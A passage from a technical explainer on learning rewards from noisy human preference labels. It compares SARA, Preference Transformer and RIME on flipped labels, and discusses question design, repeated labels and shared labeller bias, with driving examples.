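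Rajaram and colleagues compared SARA with Preference Transformer, with and without dropping high-loss labels. The scores in the table are averages over the six main robot tasks. The last column also takes DPPO into account.

| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with dropping | Tasks on which SARA scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 3 of 6 |
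| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 2 of 6 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 5 of 6 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 4 of 6 |

SARA's main advantage appears when at least 20% of the labels are flipped. With the original labels, DPPO scored 108 on one Hopper task where SARA scored 80, and it was still ahead with 10% flipped. Preference Transformer had the best score on the other Hopper task at 10%, and on one of the kitchen tasks at 10% and 40%.

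Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's overall advantage is statistically significant, but their test treats 24 results as independent when they come from only six tasks at four flip rates. The recordings may also account for some of the high scores. Training on the true reward averaged 76.2, slightly less than SARA with clean labels. On one Hopper task with 40% of labels flipped, SARA's reward had almost no correlation with the true reward (0.02), but the policy still scored 66.

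Discarding the pairs could do harm in driving. If a labeller compares two crashes and picks the milder one, SARA puts a crash in the preferred set. An emergency stop is unlike most good driving, so it may get a low reward even when it is the right response. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, a crash can score at most 2 below the best possible step before any rescaling. These problems may be solvable, but they would exist even if every label were correct.

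### Asking better questions

A question can be easy for the labeller and still informative for the algorithm. Suppose the passenger is equally likely to be bold or cautious. A bold passenger would choose overtaking 95% of the time and a cautious one 5% of the time, so the answer gives 0.71 bits of information about which kind the passenger is. If both kinds were equally likely to choose either option, the answer would give none. If random slips reversed 10% of answers, the 0.71 bits would fall to 0.42.

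Myers and colleagues designed their questions about the car's next action to be easy to answer. In simulated driving tests with an artificial expert answering, their method scored higher on average than both alternatives and asked fewer questions. The results of their study with people also favoured it. This is only indirect evidence that easy questions reduce errors, because the timing of the questions could also explain the better driving.

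Letting labellers decline to choose should remove some near-ties from the data. *RIME* tested this with simulated labellers. On four-legged walking, PEBBLE scored 620 when the labeller always named a winner, 743 when it could call near-ties equal, and 776 when it skipped pairs in which both segments were poor. The RIME algorithm's score rose from 678 to 784 with the equal option and 756 with skipping. A third algorithm, MRN, did slightly worse with either option, and the scores varied widely over only five training runs. The simulated labellers also knew exactly when two segments were nearly tied, which people don't.

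A driving project should offer "equal" and "cannot tell" as separate answers. If a labeller can't see whether there is a motorcycle in the car's blind spot, answering "equal" would teach the model that pulling out is about as good as waiting. If the labeller answers "cannot tell", the project can leave the pair out or show another camera view.

Repeated labels help when errors are independent. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repeating every pair triples the number of labels, while the robust loss needs only 1.6 times as many at that flip rate, so it makes more sense to repeat only the rare and important pairs. For example, labeling each of five crash pairs three times and taking the majority reduces the chance of at least one wrong label from 41% to 13%.

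Repeated labels can also be used to estimate the flip rate for the robust loss. If labellers judge 200 obvious pairs twice and change their answer on 18% of them, the estimated flip rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. This assumes that they don't remember their first answers. No driving experiment appears to have measured the benefit of repeated labels.

PreSa's small driving test gives some support for collecting separate safety judgements, but because unsafe clips are rare, even a low error rate can make most "unsafe" labels wrong. If 2% of clips are unsafe and labellers get 5% of their safety judgements wrong, then of every 1,000 clips they correctly mark 19 as unsafe and wrongly mark 49, so 72% of the clips marked unsafe are actually safe. Checking those 68 clips a second time would remove most of the false alarms with little extra work.

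### When labellers share the same bias

Most of these methods assume that errors are random and that most labels are right, so they can't correct a bias that most labellers share, and may even strengthen it. In the earlier example of the blind bend, labellers judge overtaking to be 0.5 better than waiting when it is actually 1 worse. Random slips in 10% of labels shrink the fitted advantage of overtaking to 0.40. Robust DPO corrects for the slips and restores it to 0.50, which is further from the true value of −1. Filters have a similar effect if nearly everyone shares the bias, because the correct labels from the few people who noticed the danger then look like mistakes.

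A filter can also mistake differences in taste for errors. If 90% of passengers like brisk driving and 10% prefer a larger gap to the car ahead, the filter may reverse the cautious passengers' labels. *RIME* acknowledges that the difference between simulated noise and real human errors needs more study.

To correct a bias that labellers share, a project must either ask them a different question or model how the bias works. For the blind bend, it could show some labellers the full clip and others a version that ends before the outcome is visible. If 62% of the first group choose overtaking but only 27% of the second group do, the difference in log-odds is 1.5, which is an estimate of how much seeing the harmless outcome changed people's judgement. The project could then subtract 1.5 from the fitted advantage of overtaking in similar clips, or use only labels from the shortened clips. Both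 corrections work only if people who can't see the outcome judge the risk correctly, which the project would have to check against crash data.
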